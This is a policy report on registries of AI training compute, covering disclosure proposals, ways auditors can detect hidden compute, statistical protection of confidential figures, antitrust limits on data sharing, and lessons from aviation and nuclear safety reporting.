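ARI argues for singling out this subject because automated research could speed up every other risk, possibly faster than regulators can revise their standards. Human oversight also shrinks as automation grows. And developers have reasons to keep their internal systems private, though those systems hold the evidence on whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or soon stalls. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on an ARI framework with the same purpose. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship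 with developers.

The public would see summaries of only one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight, plus a periodic government report on the whole industry. Developers would keep the underlying records, and the regulator or an accredited verifier could examine them if a filing raised questions. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. Those that corrected their own mistakes in good faith would be protected.

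That protection is narrower than the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act. Under ARI's plan, what the regulator finds after a filing can lead to tighter reporting duties and count in deciding whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. Corvid could truthfully report that people had checked 2% of its agents' output, and then be accused of breaking a promise to check 10%. The filings would therefore have consequences, but Corvid's lawyers would also have a reason to promise less in the framework.

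The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would keep most of this voluntary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish much more about the science behind AI progress, how well AI performs research tasks, and how far each company has automated its own research. They generally prefer publication to confidential filing, but advise against making these disclosures compulsory. They would limit legal mandates to subjects such as risk management, incidents, whistleblowers, and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

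They are cautious because they are uncertain how dangerous automated research is. They want measures that impose little burden if it turns out to be harmless, and they worry about creating a regulatory apparatus that someone later misuses. They also argue that openness would give away less than companies fear, because most frontier developers in the United States and China probably know the industry-level technical figures already. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail as recently as 2020.

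The main reason to doubt voluntary reporting is that developers have since stopped publishing facts such as their training compute, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to start again. Fist and colleagues hope that employees and industry bodies will push for openness, but disclosure declined while those same employees and bodies were there. Voluntary reporting is also somewhat at odds with their own plan for a slowdown, which would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. A government can't reward a company for moving resources unless it knows where they were before.

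### Records that other companies hold

A developer's suppliers can confirm how many chips it has and how long it used them, but they know much less about what the chips were doing. Their records are therefore most useful for finding hidden compute, which an auditor cannot find from the developer's own log.

Cloud providers have the most detailed records. Suppose Corvid rents 30,000 of its chips, and over two weeks the provider bills it for about 10.1 million GPU-hours. If Corvid's log shows only 8 million for those machines, the auditor knows that about 2.1 million are missing and which cluster to check. The provider can also measure electricity use and the traffic between chips. These measurements may help distinguish a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, from ordinary service to customers. The provider usually can't read the data itself, and customers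 would object if it could.

This check doesn't work for a developer that owns its data centres, because there is no outside provider to ask. Some of the largest cloud companies also invest in AI developers or build rival models, so an auditor should ask them for invoices and meter readings rather than their opinion of the customer.

The US government has so far treated cloud records as a way to monitor foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with malicious hacking. The reporting requirement relied on the executive order that President Trump later revoked.

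On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule on rented compute, explained in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The department will treat a data centre as a possible violator if it does not answer questions about its customers. At the useful speed of Corvid's chips, 760 of them would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers far smaller users than any training register does. But it does not cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts the department will enforce it.

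The rule will also produce a record of some chip purchases. It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The department could compare those reports with the chips an American developer says it owns in these countries.

Sales records in general put an upper limit on the compute a company bought new. If Nvidia had sold Corvid 115,000 chips and Corvid reported 100,000, the other 15,000 might be in a warehouse, broken, resold or in use somewhere Corvid had not mentioned. An auditor could ask to see them. Because so few companies make advanced chips, collecting the sales records would take only a handful of requests. This check would work badly for Google, which designs its own chips, and for second-hand or smuggled hardware.

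Data on electricity use is another source. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre owners and operators to report to a European database each year if the site's computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Corvid's chips alone draw 70 megawatts, 140 times the threshold. Operators report energy and water use, among other things, and the Commission publishes totals. Many operators were missing from the first round in 2024, so a site's absence from the database is only weak evidence that it does not exist.

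For a site that does report, the figures could expose a false claim about idle chips, because chips draw much less power when they have no work. If Corvid reported 40% of a European cluster as idle all year, but the site had used as much electricity as a cluster running at full load, an auditor would want an explanation. A yearly total is too coarse to test a single two-week report, and it cannot show whether the busy chips were serving customers or training a model. The figures also cover only Europe, though the US energy agency's survey of data centres could allow the same comparison for American sites.

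## Publishing figures without exposing rivals to one another

At the end of the year, the statistics office that held filings from Corvid and its four rivals published one total and no names. With so few companies reporting, a company that knows its own figure may still be able to work out a rival's from the total.

### What a rival would look for

The most sensitive item in Corvid's filings is probably the date of its run. A rival that learned in March of a 90-day run could expect a new model some time after June, and could bring its own launch forward or sign up large customers first. The size of the run would show how much Corvid was investing in it, and a breakdown by use would reveal its research priorities. If the share of chips on reinforcement learning doubled, other developers would suspect that Corvid had found something worth scaling up. A cloud supplier that saw Corvid had almost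 no idle chips could also charge it more for extra ones.

Some of this is already public. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers estimates of five developers' total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Listed cloud companies also publish their data centre spending.

Outsiders therefore already know much about a developer's total capacity, so publishing it would do little harm. They know much less about the dates of training runs and how developers divide chips among uses, which notifications and compute-use reports would cover.

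### Why totals fail with few reporters

Suppose only Corvid and one rival file, and the office publishes a total of 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Corvid can subtract its own 3 × 10^26 to learn that its rival used exactly 4 × 10^26, and the rival can work out Corvid's figure the same way.

When more than two companies report, a company that subtracts its own figure from the total learns only an upper limit on a rival's figure. Statistical offices must then decide whether that limit is too close to the actual figure. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), since revised as an online toolkit, describes one test, the p% rule. The office subtracts the two largest reporters' figures from the total, and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p% of the largest reporter's figure.

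The rule removes two companies because the second-largest is the best placed to estimate the largest. It can subtract its own figure from the total, which leaves the largest company's figure plus the remainder. If the remainder is small, the result is close to the largest company's figure.

If p = 10 and five companies used 60, 35, 2, 1 and 1, in units of 10^25 FLOP, the total is 99. The company that used 35 can subtract its own figure and learn that the leader used at most 64, which is less than 7% above the true figure of 60. The three smallest companies together used 4, below the 6 that the rule requires (10% of 60), so the office withholds the total.

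If the five companies had used 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, the total would be 100. Corvid, at 30, would learn only that the leader had used at most 70, well above the true figure of 40. The remainder would be 30, far above the required 4, so the office could publish the total. Although both totals cover five companies, the second is safer because the smaller companies' combined use is large enough to hide the leader's.

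The rule assumes that Corvid knows nothing about those smaller companies. If it could estimate from chip sales and job advertisements that the three had together used between 25 and 35, it could place the leader between 35 and 45. The top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom, which suggests that outsiders can't usually estimate this precisely. But AI developers share suppliers and hire one another's staff, so an office should choose a higher p for them than for companies that know less about each other.

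It should also keep p secret. If Corvid knew that p was 10 and saw the total of 100, it would know that the remainder was at least a tenth of the leader's figure. It could then lower its upper limit for that figure from 70 to just under 64.

Breaking compute down by use makes this harder, because the office has to test every figure separately. In a quarter when only two companies are pre-training a model, it can't publish the pre-training total, however many companies filed. It also has to withhold a second category, because otherwise anyone could work out the pre-training figure by subtracting the published categories from the overall total.

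### How one release undoes another

Two releases that are each safe on their own can reveal a withheld figure when combined. If the office publishes a nine-month total of 310 and a full-year total of 430, a reader can calculate that the last quarter's total was 120, even if the office withheld that figure because one company dominated it.

Published totals can also reveal how much compute a new company used. Suppose five companies report a total of 100 units of compute for the first half of the year, and six report 112 for the second. If the original five changed little, anyone who knows which company joined can estimate that it used about 12 units. A corrected total can also expose a company if the press has already identified whose filing was wrong.

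Registries in different countries can also expose each other's data. An American office might publish a total of 100 units of compute for five developers, while a European one publishes 130 for the same five and one more. If both totals use the same period and counting rules, subtracting one from the other shows that the sixth developer used 30. Neither office would have published that figure itself, and both might fail to notice that their totals reveal it.

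The defence is to keep a record of every release and test each new one against the old ones before publishing it. An office can also withhold the same categories every quarter, so that changes in what is missing don't reveal anything. Researchers who use the US Census Bureau's confidential data work under guidance from a Disclosure Review Board, and the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) tells them to consult its officers early when preparing results for release. An AI registry would need a similar check that also covers foreign registries.

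### What protection costs the reader

An office can make a figure less precise instead of withholding it, most simply by publishing a band. Corvid's run would appear as "10^26 to 10^27 FLOP", and so would a run three times as large. Readers could see the rough scale of a company's training compute but not whether it had tripled. A company near the edge of a band gets less protection, because its move into the next band reveals almost exactly how much compute it has used.

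Delaying publication lets the office release precise figures, but they are out of date when they appear. Officials still get early warning, since they see the filing at once. The delay matters much more for everyone else, because the largest training runs have been growing so fast that a year-old figure may be only a quarter of the current one. The office must also choose carefully when the delay begins. If it published Corvid's run three months after training started, rivals would learn of it just as training ended, before the model was announced. Starting the delay at the model's release would protect Corvid's launch, but it would leave out models that are never released.

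Rounded figures show large changes more reliably than small ones. If the office rounded the total of 99 to the nearest 50, it would publish 100, and the company at 35 could no longer tell whether the others had used a combined 40 or 90. But the true total could grow from 76 to 124 without changing the published figure. Percentages remain more useful after rounding. If a company cut capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%, figures rounded to the nearest ten would show a fall from 70% to 20%, which is accurate enough to check a slowdown.

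An office can also add random noise to the figures. In a table with thousands of companies, the errors mostly cancel in the total, but with five companies they don't, so a reader can't tell a real change of 10% from an error of that size. Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If Corvid's use were steady and the office added a new random error of about 10% to each of 26 fortnightly reports, anyone could average them and reduce the error to about 2%. Using the same percentage error every time would prevent this but reveal Corvid's growth rate.

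An index shows how compute use has grown without revealing the amount. The office sets the first quarter at 100 and reports later quarters relative to it, so 150 means 50% more than in the first quarter. Researchers studying trends lose very little. But if the actual figure for any quarter leaks, anyone can convert the whole series back into FLOP.

The office could also publish only the number of runs that crossed a threshold, for example that three passed 10^26 FLOP during the year. Legislators deciding whether to raise the threshold need that number most, but they would not learn whether the three runs had just passed 10^26 or come close to 10^27.

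### When rivals learn too much

The p% rule protects the companies that file, while competition law protects their customers, who may pay more when rivals know one another's plans. The most relevant competition case involves the chicken industry.

Agri Stats, an American company, collected data on prices, costs and output from competing meat processors. It audited the data, converted them to common measures and sold detailed reports to the processors, but not to the shops and restaurants that bought their meat. The US government and six states sued. According to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the head of one chicken company told investors in 2009 that he saw no point in raising production, because he had learned from the reports that "nobody's going to ramp up".

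The plaintiffs' economist found that when processors stopped taking part in Agri Stats' information sharing, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) reports that Agri Stats argued there was no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. The two sides proposed a settlement in May 2026, which leaves that dispute unresolved.

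According to the government, exchanging data is more dangerous when the data are commercially sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable, and when only one side of the market can see them. Auditing and common units made Agri Stats' reports reliable, and a collating body would also audit AI developers' filings and put them in common units. That would make the filings more useful to a regulator, but also more dangerous if rivals received them in detail.

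If Corvid learned from such a report that no rival planned a large run that year, it could postpone its next model and keep charging full price for the old one. Customers would lose, but anyone who wanted AI to develop more slowly would welcome the delay. Slowing AI development is not a goal of the law, however. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement between developers to slow down can count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutes offer only partial protection.

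### The American safe harbour and what replaced it

American companies used to have a clear rule for surveys. In the 1990s the federal competition agencies declared that, except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge surveys of health-care prices and wages that met certain conditions. Epstein Becker Green's *Antitrust Byte* lists them:

- a third party ran the survey
- the data were more than three months old
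- at least five providers contributed, none with more than 25% of any statistic
- no recipient could identify an individual provider's figures

A survey outside these limits was not automatically illegal, but the agencies would have to weigh its harm against its benefits. Companies in other industries followed the rule too.

The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it outdated, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same later that year. In December 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, and that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries. In its *Comments to the Department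 of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF asks the agencies to restore the old rule as a starting point. ITIF would presume an exchange lawful if the information was old enough, suitably aggregated and not strategic.

Until the agencies decide, the Agri Stats settlement is the most detailed guide to what they will accept. It binds only Agri Stats, which must already follow it while the court decides whether to approve it. Data must be 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if they reflect a production decision. Agri Stats must sell most of its reports to any American buyer and, with limited exceptions, can no longer show figures for individual companies. Averages in reports that cover at least half the market need data from three processors, none with more than 70% of the data. New categories in its subsidiary's price reports need data from five,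 none with more than 50% of sales.

Applied to the two groups of AI developers above, the tests give different answers.

| Test | Companies at 60, 35, 2, 1, 1 | Companies at 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| p% rule, p = 10 | Withhold | Publish |
| Former safe harbour: five companies, none above 25% | Fails | Fails |
| Agri Stats, most reports: three companies, none above 70% | Passes | Passes |
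| Agri Stats, new price categories: five companies, none above 50% | Fails | Passes |

The total for the more concentrated group passes the main Agri Stats test, even though the second-largest company could use it to estimate the leader's figure to within 7%. An office that followed only the settlement would therefore expose the largest company reporting to it. The old safe harbour was too strict for this purpose, because an industry could not have used it if one company held more than a quarter of the compute.

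How much of this applies to a registry depends on who runs it. The American law in the Agri Stats case applies only if competitors have made an agreement, and companies don't make one by each filing with the government as the law requires. The risk is low if they get back only what the public sees. It is much higher if developers set up their own body, decide what it collects and receive reports that nobody else can buy. Having an outsider run it doesn't remove the risk. A Justice Department official quoted in Mondaq's *DOJ Settlement With Agri Stats And Recent Speech Signal Heightened Scrutiny* warned that companies could face criminal charges if they knowingly pooled private data through a shared tool to set prices.

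Some in the AI industry have asked for more legal certainty about cooperation on safety, including possible antitrust exemptions. Officials are sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a partial model. It reassured companies that they could share technical details of attacks, but it distinguished those details from information on output and strategic plans, and a planned training run looks much more like a strategic plan than a technical detail.

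Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would probably be enough for a registry. An agency could state in a letter which figures a collating body may return to developers, how old the figures must be and how detailed they may be, and could change the letter if developers misused the figures.

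### Europe and the chemicals trustee

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have no equivalent of the five-company rule and set no age at which data become harmless. Properly aggregated figures are usually acceptable if it is hard to recognise any one company in them. The guidelines treat exchanges of future prices, and of current or future production capacity, as among the most serious kinds of information exchange. A company can also break the rules by accepting a rival's plans without objecting. For data that companies have a good reason to combine, the guidelines suggest a trustee, an independent party that receives each company's data and passes on only what the others may see.

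Chemical companies in Europe have worked this way for years. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it. Competitors registering the same substance generally have to do so together, partly to avoid repeating tests on animals. One of them, the lead registrant, files the shared evidence on hazards, while each company separately files its own name and the quantity it makes or imports.

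Article 25 of the law requires companies to share technical data, especially on the properties of the substance, but forbids them to exchange information on production capacity, sales volumes or market shares. They sometimes need a combined figure, for example to estimate how much of a substance reaches rivers across Europe. Each company can then send its tonnage to a trustee, often a law firm or consultancy, which adds up the figures and returns only the total. A company that wants to hide even its interest in a substance can appoint a representative to deal with the others under the representative's name.

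Even when a trustee adds up the figures, each company in a group of two can subtract its own from the total to find the other's, so the trustee must return a band or no figure at all. The European Chemicals Agency publishes total tonnage in bands, such as 100 to 1,000 tonnes, and companies can ask it to keep even the band confidential if they justify the request.

Much of this would carry over to AI. Developers could share test methods and evidence of dangerous capabilities, while compute figures went to a trustee or directly to the government. But it would be harder to separate what can be shared from what must stay confidential. A chemical's toxicity reveals little about how much of it a company plans to sell, whereas a safety test on an unreleased model can reveal that the model exists and how good it is. The chemicals trustee also works for the companies and has no power over them, so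 while it can keep each company's figures from the others, someone else has to check that the figures are true.

### A list, an annual report or open accounts

A registry can publish in three main ways, which differ in what they tell the public and rivals.

| | Named list | Anonymised annual report | Company-level disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | EU list of models with systemic risk; China's lists of services | California's report on incidents; ARI's annual report on automated research | VCAD |
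| What the public learns | Which companies or models the rules cover | Totals and trends for the industry | How each company uses its compute |
| What rivals learn | That a model exists, if the list appears before its launch | Little, if the office checks each figure | Each other's priorities, and perhaps the timing of runs |
| What it can't do | Show how much compute anyone uses | Show whether one company kept a promise | Keep a company's strategy private |

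A named list reveals the least to rivals, provided that each entry is published only once the model is released. The small number of developers causes the most trouble for an anonymised report, because rivals can more easily guess whose figures are whose. ARI's blueprint is meant to cover only a handful of companies, so its annual report would often have to omit the most interesting figures or make them less precise.

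Company-level disclosure avoids the subtraction problem because it gives up secrecy between companies. It is also the only one of the three options that lets the public check an individual company's claims, such as Anthropic's about its delayed pre-training.

### Whether openness is worth the commercial cost

Fist and colleagues argue that, at least for the automation of AI research, the public interest in what each company is doing is so great that better government policy outweighs the harm disclosure does to its business. They would make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign rivals don't know about.

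The forum post *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily* argues that the first company close to human-level AI would use as much compute as possible, as fast as possible, while trying to hide it, and that a daily public figure would expose the surge. The Agri Stats settlement also offers some support for openness, because the government addressed unequal access to information partly by making the reports available to everyone.

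But rivals can also read whatever is published. Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopolies, objects that the settlement doesn't stop sensitive information from being posted on a public website, where competitors could keep using it. Daily compute figures would have the same drawback, revealing the start of every ordinary training run along with the rare surge. A government that received those figures in confidence could notice the surge just as quickly.

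A company that publishes alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. If Corvid published its allocation and its rivals did not, the rivals would learn its priorities without revealing their own. This counts against Fist and colleagues' opposition to a legal duty to publish this information, because a duty that covered every large developer at once would at least make the exposure mutual.

Registries have the strongest reason to publish the shares of compute that each company gives to capabilities and safety research, because companies make public promises about these shares that outsiders cannot otherwise check. Rivals would learn little about the next launch if registries rounded the shares to the nearest ten percentage points and published them three months late. The case for publishing the dates of training runs is weak until the model is released, since the people who need the dates sooner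 are mostly officials.

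## Confidential safety reports in aviation and nuclear power

Rounding and delay can keep Corvid's figures from its rivals, but they don't protect it from a regulator that might punish it for what it reports. American aviation and nuclear power have dealt with this problem for decades by having a separate body hold the reports and restricting what the regulator may see or use. Because these arrangements rely on people and companies volunteering information, they are better evidence on how to get honest reports than on how to get everyone to file, which other industries do by making reports mandatory.

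### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, says the airline was United and that it had also told the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information (*Safety through confidentiality*, from the pilots' association AOPA).

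The FAA set up its own reporting scheme in April 1975, and by Connell's account it received no reports in six months. Pilots had reason to stay away because the FAA could suspend their licences, and a report of a mistake might be used as evidence against them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes another reason for distrust: participants in an earlier FAA study of near collisions believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The main airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

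The FAA turned to NASA, which already had researchers studying human error and had no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency expected more people to report if NASA received and analysed the raw reports and protected the identities of everyone involved. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

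NASA's involvement probably doesn't explain all of that jump. The FAA also sought the support of the pilots' and controllers' organisations by offering immunity and anonymity, and agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. The organisations then recommended the system to their members. Because these changes happened at the same time, we can't tell from the first quarter's figures how much of the improvement came from having a separate body.

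### From a pilot's report to the database

Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) online or on paper. Most reports now come through airlines, which collect them from staff and forward selected parts electronically. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing for the White House budget office, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines. The last full-year count in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* is 106,087, for 2023. NASA said in April 2026 that it generally received more than 10,000 reports a month, although it had received only 8,846 that February.

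Two analysts read each report within five working days. What happens next depends on the subject.

| What the report describes | Who receives it | Does NASA remove names first? |
|---|---|---|
| A crime | Justice Department and FAA | No |
| An accident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and FAA | No |
| An urgent hazard | FAA and others who might fix it | Yes |
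| Anything else | NASA's analysts, who select some reports for the public database | Yes |

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart, descends 500 feet too low, lands safely and reports the mistake. NASA's analysts combine her report with any others on the same event, and may call her to clarify a detail. They return the strip of the form that carries her name, which is her proof of filing, and keep no copy. They remove anything else that could identify her, usually replacing the airport's name with "ZZZ", then enter the report in the database and destroy the original. Around 2018, about 7% of reports reached the public database. The work costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report at the upper estimate of intake.

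NASA can't order anyone to correct a faulty aviation chart. It can only send an alert to the people responsible for the chart. After one such alert in 2023, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and said it would correct them.

### What the FAA gave up

The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, to take enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It may still act if it learns about the event another way. If radar had shown the pilot's descent, the FAA could record a violation against her. But it would not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she had sent NASA a report within ten days, and the FAA had found no other violation by her in the previous five years. This exemption from penalties doesn't apply to crimes, accidents or events that show a pilot is unqualified.

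Protection was originally broader. Until 1979, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, fought this and wanted to end immunity and keep only anonymity. According to Eisenbraun, Bond told Congress that immunity had stopped 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. On those figures, immunity stopped about a quarter of the FAA's cases. Bond also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

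Representative John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the agency, disputed the size of the loss. About 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, Burton found deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The resulting compromise protected only the person who filed the report, required that person to prove it was filed on time, and let the FAA continue its investigation.

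The president of the airline pilots' union had warned that nobody would provide detailed information if the FAA could then build a case against them. Yet intake grew from about 400 reports a month early on to more than 10,000. Much of the recent volume comes from airlines forwarding reports, so the growth doesn't prove that narrowing immunity didn't discourage reporting, but it does show that the system could survive without blanket immunity. Throughout, NASA kept control of the reports and kept removing names, and the FAA says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

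### What voluntary reports can't measure

The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends or how common different problems are. Some people don't know about the system, some have a stronger motive to file than others, and some report mainly to protect themselves. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. Honest witnesses can also be wrong, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

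Report counts are easy to misread as a measure of safety. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and controllers filed 266, but this doesn't mean that pilots made 18 times as many mistakes. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't show that safety improved.

The FAA learns from confidential reports about hazards it might otherwise miss, but it can't question the witnesses or work out how often the hazards occur. These limits are acceptable if the aim is to find a misleading chart. They would be much more serious in a registry of training runs, because a government that wants to test a model or help defend a cluster has to know who owns it.

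Removing company names from a registry of frontier training runs would achieve little, because so few companies carry them out that readers could guess which one was involved. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA removes identifying details from confidential reports, is a better model for individual employees, such as an engineer at an AI company who wants to report that someone switched off a monitoring tool overnight. NASA's method might protect the engineer, who is one of many employees, even if readers could identify the company.

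A law that compelled Corvid to file would, in principle, deal with under-reporting, but it would not make Corvid describe its own failures frankly. Pilots' experience in 1975 is still relevant to that problem.

### Flight data from competing airlines

Flight recorders supply measurements that pilots' accounts lack. Since 2007, the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined government and industry data to find safety problems that no airline could see alone. Airlines contribute flight data and reports in which their employees admit mistakes.

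Airlines would be reluctant to give their safety data to one another or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They send it instead to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. MITRE keeps each airline's data confidential, calculates combined results, and may use the data only for purposes set by the Executive Board of the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The board includes the FAA and industry, so the FAA does not direct the programme alone.

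Suppose twelve airlines fly to a mountain airport, and MITRE finds that cockpit warnings about high ground sound on 6 of every 10,000 approaches. One airline sees that its own rate is 15 and decides to retrain its pilots. It can't see which rival has the lowest rate. The FAA sees the combined figure, and if that is high, it can redesign the approach without knowing how any single airline performed. But if the airline does nothing instead, its FAA inspector may never learn from the programme that its rate is well above the combined figure.

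In 2013, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that safety inspectors still had limited access to the confidential data and that the system lacked advanced capabilities, according to HSToday. Congress ordered a follow-up review in 2018. The inspector general then found that the FAA had made progress but still needed to improve how it predicted and communicated risks.

Airlines take part because they get a comparison with other airlines that they could not calculate themselves, because FAA rules restrict the use of their data against them, and because a crash at any airline frightens every airline's passengers. But participation is voluntary, so an airline that dislikes how the FAA uses the data can stop supplying them. This gives airlines considerable influence over the access rule, which determines who may see the reports, on what grounds, and what they may do with them.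 If the FAA insisted on seeing identified data (reports from which it could recognise the airline), it might get less data than before.

AI developers legally required to report could not withdraw, so legislators would be freer to give regulators identified data. Corvid could still respond by recording less, or by classifying doubtful cases in its own favour. Airlines are less able to do this with flight recordings, because the aircraft's instruments measure speed and height the same way regardless of who will read the results. By contrast, much of a compute-use report depends on the company's judgement about which projects count as capabilities work.

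ASIAS is closer to an AI registry than ASRS is, because competing companies give sensitive data to one outside holder. But an airline's figure is much harder to infer from a total for dozens of carriers than Corvid's would be from a total for five developers. Airlines' data are also less useful to competitors, since the frequency of ground warnings on an airline's aircraft doesn't reveal its next route, while a developer's split between pre-training and reinforcement learning may reveal what it will sell next. MITRE can therefore give airlines useful comparisons at less commercial risk than a collating body would face in giving developers compute comparisons.

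Access to data does not ensure that anyone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) reports that the NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data. Board member Todd Inman criticised the FAA for "not evaluating their own data". If the data were the FAA's own, the failure can't be explained by a custodian withholding them. An AI regulator with complete access to Corvid's filings could make the same mistake if nobody was assigned to read them.

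### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants and management. Its review teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, watch people work, compare this with the industry's best practice, and give the plant's owner a confidential report and a rating.

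The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine an operator or close a plant. It relies on peer pressure. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting them. Operators accept this because one company's accident could turn the public and the government against all of them.

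INPO's pressure can take a long time to work. It had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988 INPO's president sharply criticised the company's management, and its top executives soon left. INPO had influence over the boardroom that an ordinary inspector would lack, but the shutdown order came from the NRC.

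### What the nuclear regulator sees

The NRC gets access to INPO's work through agreements, the first of which dates from 1981. An NRC official told the commissioners that all parties had signed an agreement on collecting and sharing data about plant operations (Dircks, 1981, *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*). Later versions, including NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) and its 2013 successor, also cover experience and information on safety and security. NRC staff can read INPO's plant evaluations, but they normally do so at the plant and don't put copies in the agency's public files.

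Retire Nine Mile One, a campaign group in New York, complained to a senator that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring to INPO, an operator-funded body that did not have to share its findings. GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined part of this concern in 1991. It found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections, and it found that the NRC did not routinely base regulatory action or licensing on those evaluations.

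GAO found some cases in which the NRC had not warned the industry about a hazard because INPO had already done so. Operators still learned about the hazard, but people living near a plant could miss a public warning, because the NRC publishes its notices while INPO generally keeps its messages within the industry.

The NRC can accept limits on how it uses INPO's reports because it has other sources. It stations its own inspectors at operating plants, and the law requires operators to report certain events to it. It mainly loses the freedom to use INPO's frank criticism to build a public case against an operator. An AI regulator with no inspectors and only a short list of reportable incidents would lose much more if it promised developers the same limits.

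Competition also makes INPO's model a weaker fit for AI. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so an engineer could show a visitor from another utility how a pump had failed without the company losing customers. If an AI developer invited a rival's engineers to review its training cluster, they might learn something that would help the rival win its customers. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that can charge them more for a bad review.

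AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear of a disaster that would hurt them all. After the hacking incidents of 2026, the EU's AI Office sent questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic. This fear might persuade developers to exchange lessons about incidents, but it gives them little reason to tell one another how many chips they will use for the next model.

### Whether the public can demand the reports

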